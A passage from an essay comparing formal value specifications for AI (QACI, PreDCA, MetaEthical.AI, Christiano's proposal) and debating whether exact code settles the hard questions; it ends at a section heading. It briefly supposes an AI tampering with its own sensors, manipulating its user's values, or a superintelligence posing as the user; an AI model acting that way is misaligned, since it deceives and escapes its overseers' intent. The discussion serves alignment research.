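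The distribution δ covers the period to search and gives each snapshot ω a weight δ(ω). For each pair of programs, the sum includes only the snapshots with the highest weight. This is meant to select the occurrence closest in time, so that nobody can redirect the search by planting a copy of the file elsewhere. The factor 2^−n averages over all possible replacements b′. R(g) and R(f) are the running times of the two programs on a replacement, so slow programs count for less.

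SimilarPasts measures how much history the original world shares with the altered one, so most of the weight should go to worlds that match the original until shortly before the file appears. Without it, g could return a world in which the laptop contains the new question because history diverged a thousand years earlier and somebody else owns the laptop.

Loc can only search for a file whose contents it has been given, and nobody knows Omar's answer in advance. QACI therefore tries every possible answer and measures how strongly each one turns up in the week after the question. But a short answer such as "yes" turns up everywhere, and a contrived decoder could read almost any text into random noise. To exclude such accidents, an answer π to a question k must carry a signature:

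$$\mathrm{Sign}(\pi,k)=\mathrm{ExpensiveHash}(\pi\,\|\,k)\,\|\,\pi.$$

The symbol ‖ joins two strings. A hash is a string of fixed length calculated from a longer text, and different texts should almost never have the same one. The hash must take longer to calculate than a correct decoder has time to run, so that a decoder cannot produce the signature itself. It must also require too much computation for the AI to calculate by any trick, but little enough for people to calculate. Leake and Persson mention a hash that requires a quantum computer, with the AI restricted to ordinary computers. They list these requirements but name no function that meets them, so ExpensiveHash is a primitive.

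The query itself is now short. Given a universe α, a location γ_q for the original question and a new question q′, the weight of an answer π_r is

$$\mathrm{QACI}(\alpha,\gamma_q,\xi,q')(\pi_r)=\sum_{\gamma_r}\mathrm{Loc}\big(\alpha,\;\Omega^{\to}_\alpha(\gamma_q(q')),\;\mathrm{Sign}(\pi_r,q'),\;\xi\big)(\gamma_r).$$

Suppose the original file q reached Omar's laptop on a Monday morning, and q′ is "Which of these two proofs is valid?", followed by the proofs and enough zeros to make it as long as q. Then γ_q(q′) is that Monday morning with q′ on the laptop. In most of the continuations that the laws of physics allow, Omar reads the proofs, finds a gap in the first one on Wednesday and writes "the second". His computer calculates the hash of this answer together with q′ and saves the signed file. Loc finds that file in many of the states that follow, so "the second" gets a large weight. In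 a few continuations Omar overlooks the gap, so "the first" gets a small weight. "The third" gets almost none, because hardly any continuation contains that answer with a valid signature.

The AI's goal comes from one query, with a question such as "return a good scoring of actions", which Omar has to answer with a piece of mathematics. A function, EvalMath, interprets his text, discards it if it does not parse or has no value, and otherwise evaluates it with α, γ_q, ξ and the original files as inputs. Omar's formula can itself contain another query, because a query needs exactly these inputs. He could spend his week making notes and then write a formula that passes them to another Omar on another Monday. That Omar could do the same, so one week on one laptop can define a line of thought of any length. Unlike Mei, who reflects in a single simulation for as long as she likes, Omar works in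 a chain of separate weeks and has to write down everything the next week needs.

The last formula combines the results for all the places where the question might be. Two further files help to locate it. People produce the first, μ₁, before the question, and the second, μ₂, after the question but before they start the AI. These would be very large and might include the AI's code, a full explanation of QACI, a copy of Wikipedia and a language model. If the scores are simply averaged, an action a gets

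$$\mathrm{Score}(a)=\sum_{\alpha,\,\xi,\,\gamma_{\mu_1},\,\gamma_{\mu_2},\,\gamma_q} w\;\sum_u \mathrm{Normalize}\big(\mathrm{QACI}_0(\alpha,\gamma_q,\xi)\big)(u)\;u(a),$$

where w is the combined weight of the universe, the shared information and the three locations. QACI₀ is the distribution over the scoring functions u that Omar's answers produce. The sum leaves out any hypothesis in which μ₂ does not come after the question.

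Normalization can change which action wins. Suppose there are two candidate locations for the question, with weights 0.006 and 0.002. In the first, the signed answers that Loc finds have a total weight of only 0.0001, and they score action X at 0.9 and action Y at 0.4. In the second, the signed answers have a total weight of 0.01, and they score X at 0.1 and Y at 0.8. Without normalization, Y would win by about six to one, only because answers are easier to find in the less probable location. Normalize scales the answer weights in each location to add up to one, so X wins by 0.0056 to 0.0040.

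Leake and Persson were not sure that averaging was right. They also considered a bargaining rule meant to make threats between scoring functions harder, and marked both options with a question mark.

QACI scores actions rather than worlds because Leake and Persson assumed an AI that acts only once. The AI has a fixed set of observations and chooses one string from a finite list of possible actions, and the designers carry out that action. Leake and Persson could have had QACI return a utility function over worlds, but they saw no benefit, even for making the goal easier for the AI to guess. The one possible advantage they mention is that an AI with such a function might care less about cases where it is inside a hostile simulation and has little influence on the future. They did not know how this would work or whether it would help. Scoring actions loses little, because Omar's formula receives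 a full description of the universe and can score each action by its consequences.

### PreDCA: what the user is good at achieving

Mei and Omar don't have to state their values at the beginning, but both eventually have to write something down. PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) instead infers a person's values from behaviour. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, presented it in a talk, and Leake wrote out the formulas in *PreDCA*. The AI has to find the program that its user's mind runs, infer that program's goals, and help achieve them.

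A PreDCA AI first needs to know which programs are running in the world. Kosoy built PreDCA on infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which a hypothesis covers both the physical world and the outputs of all programs. The AI's degrees of belief also express how uncertain it is about the probabilities themselves. The AI can test whether a program is running by imagining that the program had a different output. For example, the AKS algorithm decides whether a number is prime, and it outputs "true" for 2^82,589,933 − 1. If the world would look different had the output been "false", something in the world is running the algorithm on that number; otherwise, nothing is.

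Many running programs are not agents. To tell how good a program G is at pursuing a utility function U, Kosoy compares it with random alternatives. A policy is a rule that maps everything an agent has seen and done to its next action. G* is the policy that G actually follows, and ⌈G⌉ is the boundary through which G receives inputs and acts. U(⌈G⌉, π) is the utility of the world if something with policy π were inside that boundary. The measure is

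$$g(G|U)=-\log \Pr_{\pi}\big[\,U(\lceil G\rceil,\pi)\;\ge\;U(\lceil G\rceil,G^*)\,\big],$$

where π is a random policy. The harder it is to do as well as G by chance, the higher is g. With logarithms to base 2, g is 1 if half of all policies do at least as well, and 10 if only one in 1,024 does.

By this measure alone, everything would look like a brilliant agent. Leake gives the example of a table, which is extremely good at being exactly the table it is. PreDCA therefore subtracts K(U), the Kolmogorov complexity of the utility function U, from g, so the probability that G has utility function U is proportional to 2^(g − K(U)). Suppose a user makes ten yes-or-no choices, giving 1,024 possible policies, and ends up with a cup of tea. With invented complexities, three explanations compare as follows.

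| Utility function | Policies that do at least as well | g | K(U) | g − K | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having tea | 4 of 1,024 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 92.8% |
| Making exactly these ten choices | 1 of 1,024 | 10 | 14 | −4 | 1.4% |
| Indifference to everything | 1,024 of 1,024 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 5.8% |

The second description fits the user perfectly, but the perfect fit doesn't justify the extra bits needed to write the description down. Indifference is easy to write down but explains nothing. Ku's criteria of compression and ambition exclude similar candidates, though PreDCA compares what a program achieves, while MetaEthical.AI compares how the brain works internally.

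The AI still has to tell the user apart from all the other agents in the world. It looks for the user among its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. Infinitely many programs could have produced a precursor's behaviour, so the AI chooses the one with the highest g − K. It then looks for a precursor close to its own start in the chain of causes, where someone typing at the keyboard is closer than someone in the next room. The precursor's g must also lie in the range expected of humans, to exclude a superintelligence posing as the user. If several candidates remain, the AI combines their utility functions.

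PreDCA uses only the values the user had before the AI existed. Otherwise, an AI that could change its user's values might find it easier to make the user want something simple than to provide what the user wants now. But this restriction also fixes the user's values, and PreDCA as Leake describes it has no step in which people reflect or correct their mistakes. Ana, the smoker who wishes she did not want cigarettes, would get the utility function that best explains all her behaviour, including smoking and throwing packets away. Whether that function ranks smoking above not smoking depends on how often she does each.

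Kosoy presented PreDCA as a set of parts worked out to different degrees. The measure g has an exact formula, but the human range of g and the required closeness to the AI's start do not, so they are underspecified, just as "discomfort" is in the driving example.

It is unclear whether anyone was still developing QACI or PreDCA in 2026. In early 2026, Leake still described herself as head of research at Orthogonal, and there appears to be no announcement that she has revised or given up QACI. Kosoy's research team had become a separate organization with new funding by mid-2025, according to ALTER Israel (2025), which still gave it some administrative support. This suggests work on the underlying theory was continuing, though not necessarily on PreDCA itself.

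The four specifications differ most in what someone has to provide before the formulas mean anything.

| Specification | Where the values come from | What someone must supply | What is uncomputable |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaEthical.AI | Higher-order preferences in the brain, applied to the person's other values | Complete causal models of the world and of human brains; a division of the world into outcomes | The Kolmogorov complexity of rival accounts of a brain |
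| Christiano's proposal | The number a simulated person returns after reflection | Recordings of one person; a simulated environment | The simplest model that fits the recordings; whether the programs the person runs ever stop |
| QACI | The scoring formula a person would write in reply to a question | The question and two observation files; a suitable hash function; a person to answer | Which decoders and encoders always stop; the value of an arbitrary formula in an answer |
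| PreDCA | The utility function that best explains the user's behaviour before the AI existed | A prior over worlds and the outputs of programs; a human range for g; a test of closeness to the AI | The Kolmogorov complexity of utility functions; the outputs of all programs |

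## The case that exact code is progress

The people who write these four specifications regard an exact definition as progress, even though nobody will ever run any of them on the real world. Their strong claim is that the code shows that a good target for an AI exists, and that the only remaining work is to approximate it. Their weak claim, which someone can accept while rejecting the strong one, is that anyone who could not solve a problem even with unlimited computing power does not yet understand it.

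### Only approximation left

Ku divides philosophy into normative reasoning and conceptual analysis. Conceptual analysis turns an unclear question into a well-defined empirical or mathematical one. MetaEthical.AI replaces the unclear question "What should Ana want?" with the question of what a certain function returns for Ana's brain. If the replacement is right, the only remaining uncertainties are neuroscientific and mathematical.

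One LessWrong commenter counted Ku's program as the third milestone in the theory of human-friendly AI. The first was Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to follow what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and the second was Christiano's 2016 idea of building a capable AI out of many copies of a weaker, trusted one. The commenter thought Ku's scheme could conceivably be enough to solve the problem, and that "surely" someone could build a bounded version with heuristic models.

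The code does not support that "surely". The key to an encrypted file is exactly defined, and an unlimited computer would find it by trying every key, but a guess with 127 of its 128 bits right is as useless as a random one. In chess, by contrast, a program that looks only a few moves ahead plays tolerably. We cannot tell from an exact definition of values which case it resembles.

*The formal goal is a pointer* (2024) argues that a very capable AI would learn what people value anyway, so its goal would only need to single out those values, even if the procedure for doing so is uncomputable. But if the definition singles out something else, the AI will pursue that instead. The strong claim therefore depends on the definition being correct, and an exact definition can still be wrong.

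### The oracle test

Leake, writing for Orthogonal, proposed testing whether a goal is correct by considering what a mathematical oracle with unlimited computation would do if given that goal. The goal passes if the oracle would take desirable actions. The remaining task is then to build an AI with limited computation that takes satisfactory ones.

The test excludes goals that look good only while a weak system pursues them. In Leake's *an evangelion dialogue explaining the qaci alignment plan*, one character suggests asking the AI for whatever output would make its future observations look like a nice world. A weak AI might improve the world a little, but an unlimited one would tamper with its own sensors. Leake wants a goal that is safe at every level of capability above some threshold. The designers must then make sure the AI is past that threshold when they start it.

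Nobody has an oracle, so people can apply the test only by argument. For QACI, they would have to show that the simplest decoders find Omar's real file rather than an accidental match, and that Omar would write a sensible formula. They would also need a finished definition, because an oracle can't evaluate an incomplete one. Leake and Persson believed that their version had "most critical details filled in".

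Even a goal that passed might be impossible for a real AI to pursue. Leake treats this as a separate problem, to be solved assuming the mathematics already specifies the right goal. The division is reasonable, since otherwise a critic can answer any defence of the goal or the AI by raising a doubt about the other. But success on one problem is then no evidence of success on the other. Leake did not expect the plan to avert disaster in most possible futures, and perhaps not even in a tenth of them.

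### Goals that survive a change of concepts

Leake also argues for writing the goal in mathematics rather than in words. Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied the theory of safe AI, illustrates the problem in *MIRI's Approach* (2015). He imagines an AI that has to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms each bonded to four others. The AI then improves its model of physics. The new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, and later perhaps only quantum fields, but nothing labelled "carbon atom". The AI has to decide what its goal now refers to, and it may not decide as its designers would have.

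Words like "person" are even more likely to become unclear in new situations. If an AI learns to copy minds, our present use of the word does not determine whether deleting one of two copies kills somebody.

Leake wants the AI's goal to stay fixed whatever the AI learns about physics, just as the smallest prime number above a million is always 1,000,003. QACI's formula defines universes as computations and describes how to find a file inside them, so the meaning of its symbols doesn't depend on how the AI models the world. When the AI replaces a theory of atoms with one of fields, it may revise its estimate of what the formula returns, but the formula stays the same.

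A commenter objected that an AI's understanding of mathematics could drift too, since philosophers still argue about the foundations of mathematics. The objection is weak for finite calculations, because the rival schools agree on them. It is slightly stronger for the uncomputable parts, because QACI's sums depend on which programs stop, and intuitionists, a minority among mathematicians, will not assert that a program either stops or runs forever unless there is a proof for that program. Even so, the meaning of "stops" is far more stable than the meaning of "person".

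The argument is weaker for MetaEthical.AI. Ku's function takes a model of the world as an input, and she suggested that the AI might divide that world into outcomes. If the AI revises its model, the function stays the same but its input changes, so the result may change too. QACI avoids this, but it requires choosing a set of possible universes and a measure of simplicity in advance. If that choice gives our universe almost no weight, the formula will keep pointing to the wrong place however much the AI learns.

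Some human concepts may also be impossible to express in mathematics without changing them. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* looks for definitions of notions such as manipulation that would still hold under a different set of concepts, but argues that people's own understanding of these notions rests on a confused picture of the world. If so, an exact definition would have to either reproduce the confusion or depart from what people mean.

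### The argument from unlimited computing power

The weak claim has a long history in chess. In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine then on show, must hide a human player. He reasoned that each step of a mechanical calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move follows necessarily from another. Poe was right about the hidden player, but he was wrong about machines because he lacked the idea of searching through possible moves.

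In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Claude Shannon (1950) described how exhaustive search could, in principle, play perfect chess. He calculated that a machine examining one line of play per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years for the first move.

Shannon then made the search practical with a program that looks only a few moves ahead and scores the resulting positions with a rough formula. A queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small corrections for weak pawns and freedom of movement. If White has three moves, and Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, White plays the first. A perfect player chooses in the same way but uses the true results of the game as its scores.

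It took another 47 years and further ideas, such as a way to skip lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move, before the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. In *Unbounded analysis*, Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, draws the lesson that someone who cannot state a solution even for an unlimited computer is confused about what work needs doing, though someone who can may still be decades from a practical one.

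Soares applied this to the diamond example by giving the AI a computer the size of Jupiter, and thought that even then nobody could write the program. If the AI only had to earn points from a box it could not tamper with, a bounded version of AIXI would be enough. But AIXI's hypotheses only predict observations and rewards. The AI cannot look inside a hypothesis and count the diamonds, so writing the program requires a missing idea rather than more speed.

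One version of the argument is valid. A program that works on an ordinary computer also works on an unlimited one, so if no program could solve a problem with unlimited computing, none can solve it on an ordinary computer. But the weak claim is about what people know, and engineers can produce a working system through automated search or training without being able to explain it.

Soares replies with an experiment from 2002 in which Bird and Layzell let a genetic algorithm design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design ignored the capacitors an engineer would have used and instead used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver, amplifying a signal from a nearby computer. It worked in that laboratory but would have failed in a room without the computer. People need to know why a system works when a first failure could be catastrophic, which is the best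 reason to accept the weak claim.

A solution that assumes unlimited computing power may still be of little practical help. For example, a program could sort a list of 20 names by trying every order until it finds the right one, which could mean checking up to 2.4 × 10^18 orders. This method makes clear what "sorted" means, but the usual fast methods, such as sorting two halves and merging them, are not based on it.

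A commenter on Soares's post thought that imagining unlimited computing could direct attention to the wrong question. An unlimited reasoner can replace its models of the world with the most fundamental one, so it has to work out what "carbon" means if that model has no atoms. A limited reasoner would keep several models and switch between them. Its designers would have to keep "carbon" in one model linked to the right pattern in another, and they could study that problem by experiment.

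Negative results about idealized agents carry over to real agents more reliably than positive ones. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* (2025) gives a minimum amount of communication that aligning agents can require in the worst case, even if they are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. The task is at least as hard for real agents. A proof that idealized agents can succeed would be much weaker evidence about real ones, because the success might depend on computing power that real agents lack.

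### Why chess was an easier case

Shannon chose chess partly because it is "sharply defined" in both its moves and its goal. Full search gives perfect play only because everyone agrees which final positions are wins. People had no such agreement about values, so an exhaustive search through possible futures would have nothing to work backwards from.

In a fairer comparison, Shannon would have recordings of chess games but no rule book, and would need to work out what the players want. Strong players usually resign long before checkmate, so he would have to infer a goal that the recordings hardly ever show. Ku and Kosoy similarly try to infer values from brains and behaviour, while the approaches of Christiano and Leake are closer to asking a player. Shannon could check his answer with any chess club, but an account of human values can't be checked this way because people disagree about what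 to value.

Soares also mentions probability theory. Philosophers and mathematicians reasoned themselves into paradoxes for centuries before Andrey Kolmogorov gave it an accepted foundation in the 1930s. This is a better precedent, but a limited one. Kolmogorov's axioms require the probabilities of rain and no rain to add up to one, but they don't determine how likely rain is or whether a probability is a degree of belief or a long-run frequency, which people still dispute. Mathematicians could leave such questions open, but a specification of values has to settle them because the AI would have to act on the answers.

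### Four meanings of "coherent"

Yudkowsky described this kind of research as trying to find a coherent target for an AI, and Leake adds that the target should be entirely mathematical. "Coherent" can mean several things, and exact code does not guarantee all of them.

| Meaning | A specification that lacks it | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The program denotes something | A driving score that uses "discomfort" without defining it | Fixed semantics and a definition for every term |
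| It contains no contradiction | f(n) = 1 − f(n), for whole numbers | A proof, or an example that meets every condition |
| It has one answer for every input | "The shortest program that fits the recordings", if two are equally short | A proof that an answer always exists, and a rule for ties |
| Its answer is what we would want | "Maximize the number of people who report being happy" | Evidence and argument about values |

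Code comes closest to guaranteeing the first meaning by itself, because a compiler rejects most undefined terms. It also forces an author to deal with contradictions, though not necessarily well. "Always keep promises" and "always save lives" conflict when keeping a promise would let someone die. A program that checks for promises first will let the person die, and swapping two lines reverses the decision. The program removes the contradiction by letting the order of its lines settle an ethical question.

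Ties raise the same problem. Suppose Ku's program merged rankings by choosing the ranking with the fewest disagreements, and three neighbours ranked smoking indoors, smoking on the balcony and not smoking as follows.

| Neighbour | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Indoors | Balcony | Not at all |
| Second | Balcony | Not at all | Indoors |
| Third | Not at all | Indoors | Balcony |

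Each neighbour's ranking has a total of four disagreements with the other two, and every other possible ranking has a total of five with all three. The rule alone therefore leaves three winners. A program that returned the first winner it found would give a single answer, but that answer would depend on the order in which it read the neighbours' rankings.

The function in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* did not rank gambles, so it also failed to return an output for every input. The reader could find this gap because Ku had stated exactly what her function returned, which is good evidence that precision helps critics. It does not show that the repaired function returns what people would want.

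Ku suggested in *25 min talk on metaethical.ai with questions from Stuart* checking whether our concept of "ought" matches the theory in the program. Ideally, an adequate first version of the theory would also correct itself until it was right. But the check relies on a theory of what concepts mean, and if it used the program's own theory, an error there could go unnoticed. She also suggested two more independent checks, in which people would examine the AI's working and see how it does on unrelated philosophical problems.

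### The scaffold

Ku hoped that replacing a component of her scaffold would be like replacing Newtonian mechanics rather than phlogiston. Newton's laws survive as a good approximation to relativity at low speeds. Chemists once thought that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston, which turned out not to exist.

Some parts of the code would be easy to replace. Someone with a different view of fair compromise, for example, could rewrite only the function that merges people's utilities. Disagreement is also more productive when a critic can name the function at fault instead of objecting that ethics is too complicated to program.

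Other objections concern more than one component. A reader of *25 min talk on metaethical.ai with questions from Stuart* proposed inferring preferences from all kinds of data about people and simultaneously working out how those preferences fit into the AI's model of the world. This would change the program's inputs and merge steps that Ku keeps separate.

The same reader imagined a being that knew every particle in a brain and could predict each movement from physics. It would have no use for beliefs and desires, so calling them the better explanation raises the question "better explanation for whom?" The reader would want such a being to use his own standards when interpreting him. Ku's program contains standards she chose, and they affect every later step.

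Ku thought that some of her theory's flavour might survive even if people replaced every component. The surviving part might be little more than Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to work out what people would value on reflection and combine the results.

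## The case that the code hides the hard parts

It is easy to write a complete program for ethics if somebody else supplies the hard part. The program takes an action a and the correct moral theory t, and returns the theory's verdict on the action:

$$\mathrm{right}(a,t)=t(a).$$

It compiles and its types fit, but it is worthless, because everything people dispute about ethics is in t. Sceptics suspect that exact specifications of values are longer versions of the same trick. A program is only as definite as its inputs, and moving a disputed term from the code to the inputs lets the program compile without settling the dispute. Constants can hide a dispute equally well. An author who has no idea how heavily to weigh simplicity against charity can type 1.0, and the program will still compile.

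Ku's exchange with the reader who doubted her code came close to this point. The reader was asked to name a function that nobody knew how to compute, and picked out two steps, finding a brain's decision algorithm and working out the values of its rational self. The reader then asked whether Ku was assuming emulations of a few adult brains. Ku replied in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* that she more or less was. A sceptic can accept that the reader found no undefined function and still object to what the functions take for granted.

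The comparison with right(a, t) is unfair to Ku in one respect, because her inputs describe neurons and causes and contain no moral terms, so her program has to derive values from them. The strength of the objection therefore depends on the primitives, which are the inputs, constants and functions that a specification uses without fully defining them. More data or computing power might settle some primitives, but others would still need a philosophical choice.

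| Primitive | What data or computing could settle | What someone would still have to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model of the world | Which causes have which effects | The variables, and which events count as the same outcome |
| Brain models | How each brain works | Whose brains to include |
| Implementation criterion | Whether a brain meets a given criterion | The criterion |
| Weights for fit, simplicity and charity | Which account of a brain wins at given weights | The weights |
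| Reference language for complexity | An upper bound on an account's length in a given language | The language |
| Social welfare function | The compromise that a given rule produces | The rule |
| QACI's encodings | Whether an encoding meets stated conditions | What counts as "reasonable" |
| QACI's physics | Which laws our universe follows | How much weight each possible universe gets |
| QACI's hash function | Whether a candidate is costly enough to calculate | Little, once the requirements are exact |

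The brain models come closest to an ordinary scientific problem. Nobody has a complete causal model of a human brain, but better scanners and more computing power would bring one nearer. Better models would not settle Ku's decision to use adult human brains, which leaves out children and animals except to the extent that adults care about them. A neuroscientist could model a six-year-old's brain perfectly and still not know whether to include it.

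### When a brain counts as running an algorithm

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary object such as a rock runs every program of a simple kind. If we divide the seven minutes after noon into seven states of the rock, one for each minute, and call the odd ones A and the even ones B, then the rock has run a program that alternates between A and B. Searle (2002), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, first published in 1990, similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in its moving molecules matches the program's structure. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that a system runs a program only if it would also have taken the right steps from the program's other states and on other inputs, including those that never occur. He found that a rock with a clock and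 a dial could still pass this test for programs without inputs. He therefore also required the program's state to have several parts, each in its own region of the system and each changing as the program requires. An object rigged to pass this stricter test with three parts would have to grow about 5 × 10^47 times larger within 100 steps.

Ku's compression criterion also helps answer thought experiments in which a rock or a wall counts as running a program. To find WordStar in a wall, someone has to list, moment by moment, which pattern of molecules stands for which state of the program. If this list counts toward the length of the account, the account is no shorter than the record it is supposed to explain. *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn*, an essay posted online, rejects the same thought experiments on grounds of computational complexity.

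Searle did not expect tighter conditions to help, because he thought observers assign computations to physical systems rather than discover them there, much as an engineer decides which voltage counts as a 1. Chalmers thought that whether a system meets his conditions for a particular program is an objective fact. But he expected a brain to meet them for many programs at once, at different levels of detail, and thought our choice between these descriptions might depend on our purposes. Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, argued that theories designed to avoid Putnam's and Searle's conclusion are still consistent with a weaker version of it. The possibility that a brain runs many programs matters more to Ku than the rock does, because MetaEthical.AI has to choose one of them and give that program's preferences to an AI.

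Chalmers also left his conditions unfinished. A computer with virtual memory keeps the same variable in different places at different times, so requiring a separate region for each part may exclude systems that do run the program. But dropping that requirement without replacing it would leave only the weaker conditions that he had already found too easy to meet. A brain may well store Ana's beliefs and preferences in overlapping groups of neurons, so Ku's program needs to address this problem. *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* lists a dozen authors who have replied to Putnam and Searle, and notes that they generally add constraints to the mapping between the physical states and the program's. Neuroscience can test whether Ana's brain meets a given set of constraints, but it cannot determine which set is right.

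### How much charity is worth

Suppose that two readings of Ana's brain both pass the test for implementation. On reading A, Ana simply wants cigarettes, and she throws packets away by mistake. On reading B, she wants cigarettes and also wants to be rid of that desire, so throwing packets away makes sense. Reading B takes more bits to write down but is more charitable, since it makes more of what she does rational. With invented figures, and a charity score between 0 and 1, let the program choose the reading with the higher value of

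$$\text{score} = 10 \times \text{weight} \times \text{charity} - \text{bits}.$$

| | Bits | Charity | Score at weight 1 | Score at weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading A | 40 | 0.6 | −34 | −28 |
| Reading B | 46 | 0.95 | −36.5 | −27 |

The program selects reading A at weight 1 and reading B at weight 2, switching at about 1.71. On reading A, Ana has no higher-order preference that could count against smoking, so the program returns a utility function that ranks smoking first. On reading B, it may return the opposite. Both readings agree with everything her neurons do or would do, so a brain scan can't be used to choose between them, and in this case the values the program assigns to her depend on the weight.

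The choice of reference language can also change which reading wins. A language with a compact notation for preferences about preferences might shorten reading B, and shortening it by three bits would be enough for B to win at weight 1 as well.

A defender could reply that the weight is not arbitrary, because it is part of what we mean by "preference". We could try different weights on people whose values nobody disputes and reject any that produce absurd readings. This would narrow the range, but Ana's case is interesting because people would disagree about her. Ku gave a reason for valuing charity in a separate discussion about consciousness. She argued that we need a compelling reason to interpret someone as speaking falsely nearly all the time when we could interpret them as often speaking the truth. Her argument supports a weight above zero, but we can't use it to choose between 1 and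 2.

The same gap remains in Ku's answer to the reader who asked "better explanation for whom?" She had earlier suspected him of doubting that beliefs and desires objectively exist. As a functionalist, she did not share this doubt, because she thinks a physical state counts as a belief or a desire if it plays the right role. Her answer is reasonable if the question is whether Ana has preferences at all. But two different sets of preferences could both play suitable roles, and then someone's standard of explanation has to decide between them. The reader wanted an AI to use his standard, but the AI would need some other standard to interpret him and find out what his was.

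### Who judges a distortion

When the program works out what a person would value on reflection, it gives weight to a lack of distortion. One reader of *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* raised a similar question about this, asking how anyone could tell a distortion from a rational change, or measure how much distortion had taken place. Ku answered that she could only repeat her definition, which counts a change as a distortion if the person's own higher-order criteria do not govern it. She needed the definition because the program has to simulate each continuation in particular circumstances, which bring influences of their own.

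This is a good answer to who judges distortion, since Ana's own criteria do, but it is less helpful for measuring how much distortion has occurred. Suppose that in one continuation Ana loses her love of jazz, and in another she becomes slightly less loyal to her friends, and that neither change has anything to do with her higher-order criteria. Both are distortions, but the definition does not determine which has taken her further from herself. A program that weights continuations by their lack of distortion needs a formula for comparing such changes, and nobody could find that formula by studying more brains.

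Mixed causes are also difficult. Suppose Ana reads about lung disease while a stomach bug is making smoke repulsive to her, and afterwards she no longer wants cigarettes. Her reasoning explains part of the change and the illness explains another part. With a complete causal model, the program could calculate what would have happened without each one. But if either would have been enough alone, the program still needs a rule for dividing the credit.

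The definition also depends on the choice between the two readings of Ana's brain. Only reading B gives her a higher-order preference against the craving. On reading A, she has no criterion that giving up cigarettes would satisfy, so removing the craving would count as a distortion, however carefully she had thought about it. The weight on charity therefore affects the result a second time.

### How to combine people and divide outcomes

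Once the program has a utility function for each person, it needs a social welfare function to merge them. More computing power would let us calculate the result of any rule we chose, but the rules reflect different views of what is fair. Ku's image of a centre of gravity does not specify how to measure distances between people, or whether someone who cares intensely should count for more than someone who hardly cares.

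Peter Eckersley, of the Partnership on AI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, argued that this is a practical problem for AI as well as a philosophical one. He wrote that several impossibility theorems proved by ethicists appear to show that any formal definition of what is good for a population will violate strong ethical intuitions. For example, a rule that maximizes total wellbeing can favour an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living over a smaller one that flourishes. A rule that maximizes average wellbeing avoids this, but it can count against creating a happy person who would be slightly less happy than everyone else. Ku's program avoids part of this difficulty because it merges the values of a given set of people, but it still needs a rule for handling their disagreements, including any about future populations.

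How the world is divided into outcomes, which Ku took as given, can change a rule's result. When the three neighbours disagreed about smoking, their combined rankings formed a circle, so the rule of fewest disagreements produced a three-way tie. A finer description of the world might split "balcony" into "balcony in summer" and "balcony in winter". All three prefer summer to winter, and both options keep the balcony's old place in each neighbour's ranking relative to the other options.

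| Neighbour | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Indoors | Balcony in summer | Balcony in winter | Not at all |
| Second | Balcony in summer | Balcony in winter | Not at all | Indoors |
| Third | Not at all | Indoors | Balcony in summer | Balcony in winter |

Nobody has changed their mind, but the tie is gone. The first neighbour's ranking has six disagreements in total with the three neighbours' rankings, and every other possible ranking has at least seven, so smoking indoors wins. Two of the three neighbours put indoors above the balcony, and two put the balcony above not smoking. Both majorities now count twice because they involve the balcony, while the majority that prefers not smoking to smoking indoors still counts once.

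We cannot determine from physics whether a balcony in July and a balcony in January are one outcome or two. Describing every outcome in the finest physical detail would not help, because some outcomes would then have more microscopic variants than others, and counting the variants would itself weight the outcomes. Ku could choose a different rule, one whose result stays the same when an outcome is split into several, but she would have to defend that rule too.

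### QACI's inputs

Many of QACI's primitives look more technical. Cryptographers could search for a suitable hash function, and might find one or show that none exists. Leake and Persson provisionally set the length of the signature at 2^31 bits, or about 270 megabytes, because it felt like enough. They thought that if it wasn't, something was fundamentally wrong with the whole scheme and no manageable length would work. They also hoped to find a more formal definition of the hash that includes a check that neither the decoders nor the AI can calculate it.

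Leake and Persson's encoding, which turns mathematical objects into strings of bits, has to give different objects different strings and otherwise be "reasonable". Suppose an encoding writes each whole number followed by its prime factors. Different numbers get different strings, but each string includes factors that might otherwise take a very long time to calculate. Leake and Persson give examples of the constraints that "reasonable" entails, but not a complete list. A mathematician could probably complete it without taking a position on ethics.

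Evidence can inform only some of QACI's assumptions about physics. Leake and Persson's universal quantum Turing machine should cover our universe if the laws of physics amount to a quantum algorithm, and experiments can bear on whether they do. But QACI also requires a starting weight for each initial state. Observation can rule out universes that do not match the files, but it cannot determine those weights. Leake and Persson chose weights under which a world-state like ours would "hopefully" not be exponentially improbable.

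QACI leaves the more obviously philosophical work to Omar, as Christiano's proposal leaves it to Mei. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that Christiano's proposal replaces the question of what is right and wrong with the question of how long to run the simulation. People have thought about right and wrong for thousands of years, but nobody has useful intuitions about whether a person should reflect for a thousand years or a million. The choice is harmless if Mei would reach the same conclusion either way, but if she keeps changing her mind, whoever decides how long the simulation runs has unknowingly chosen the AI's values.

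### Whether reasonable choices agree

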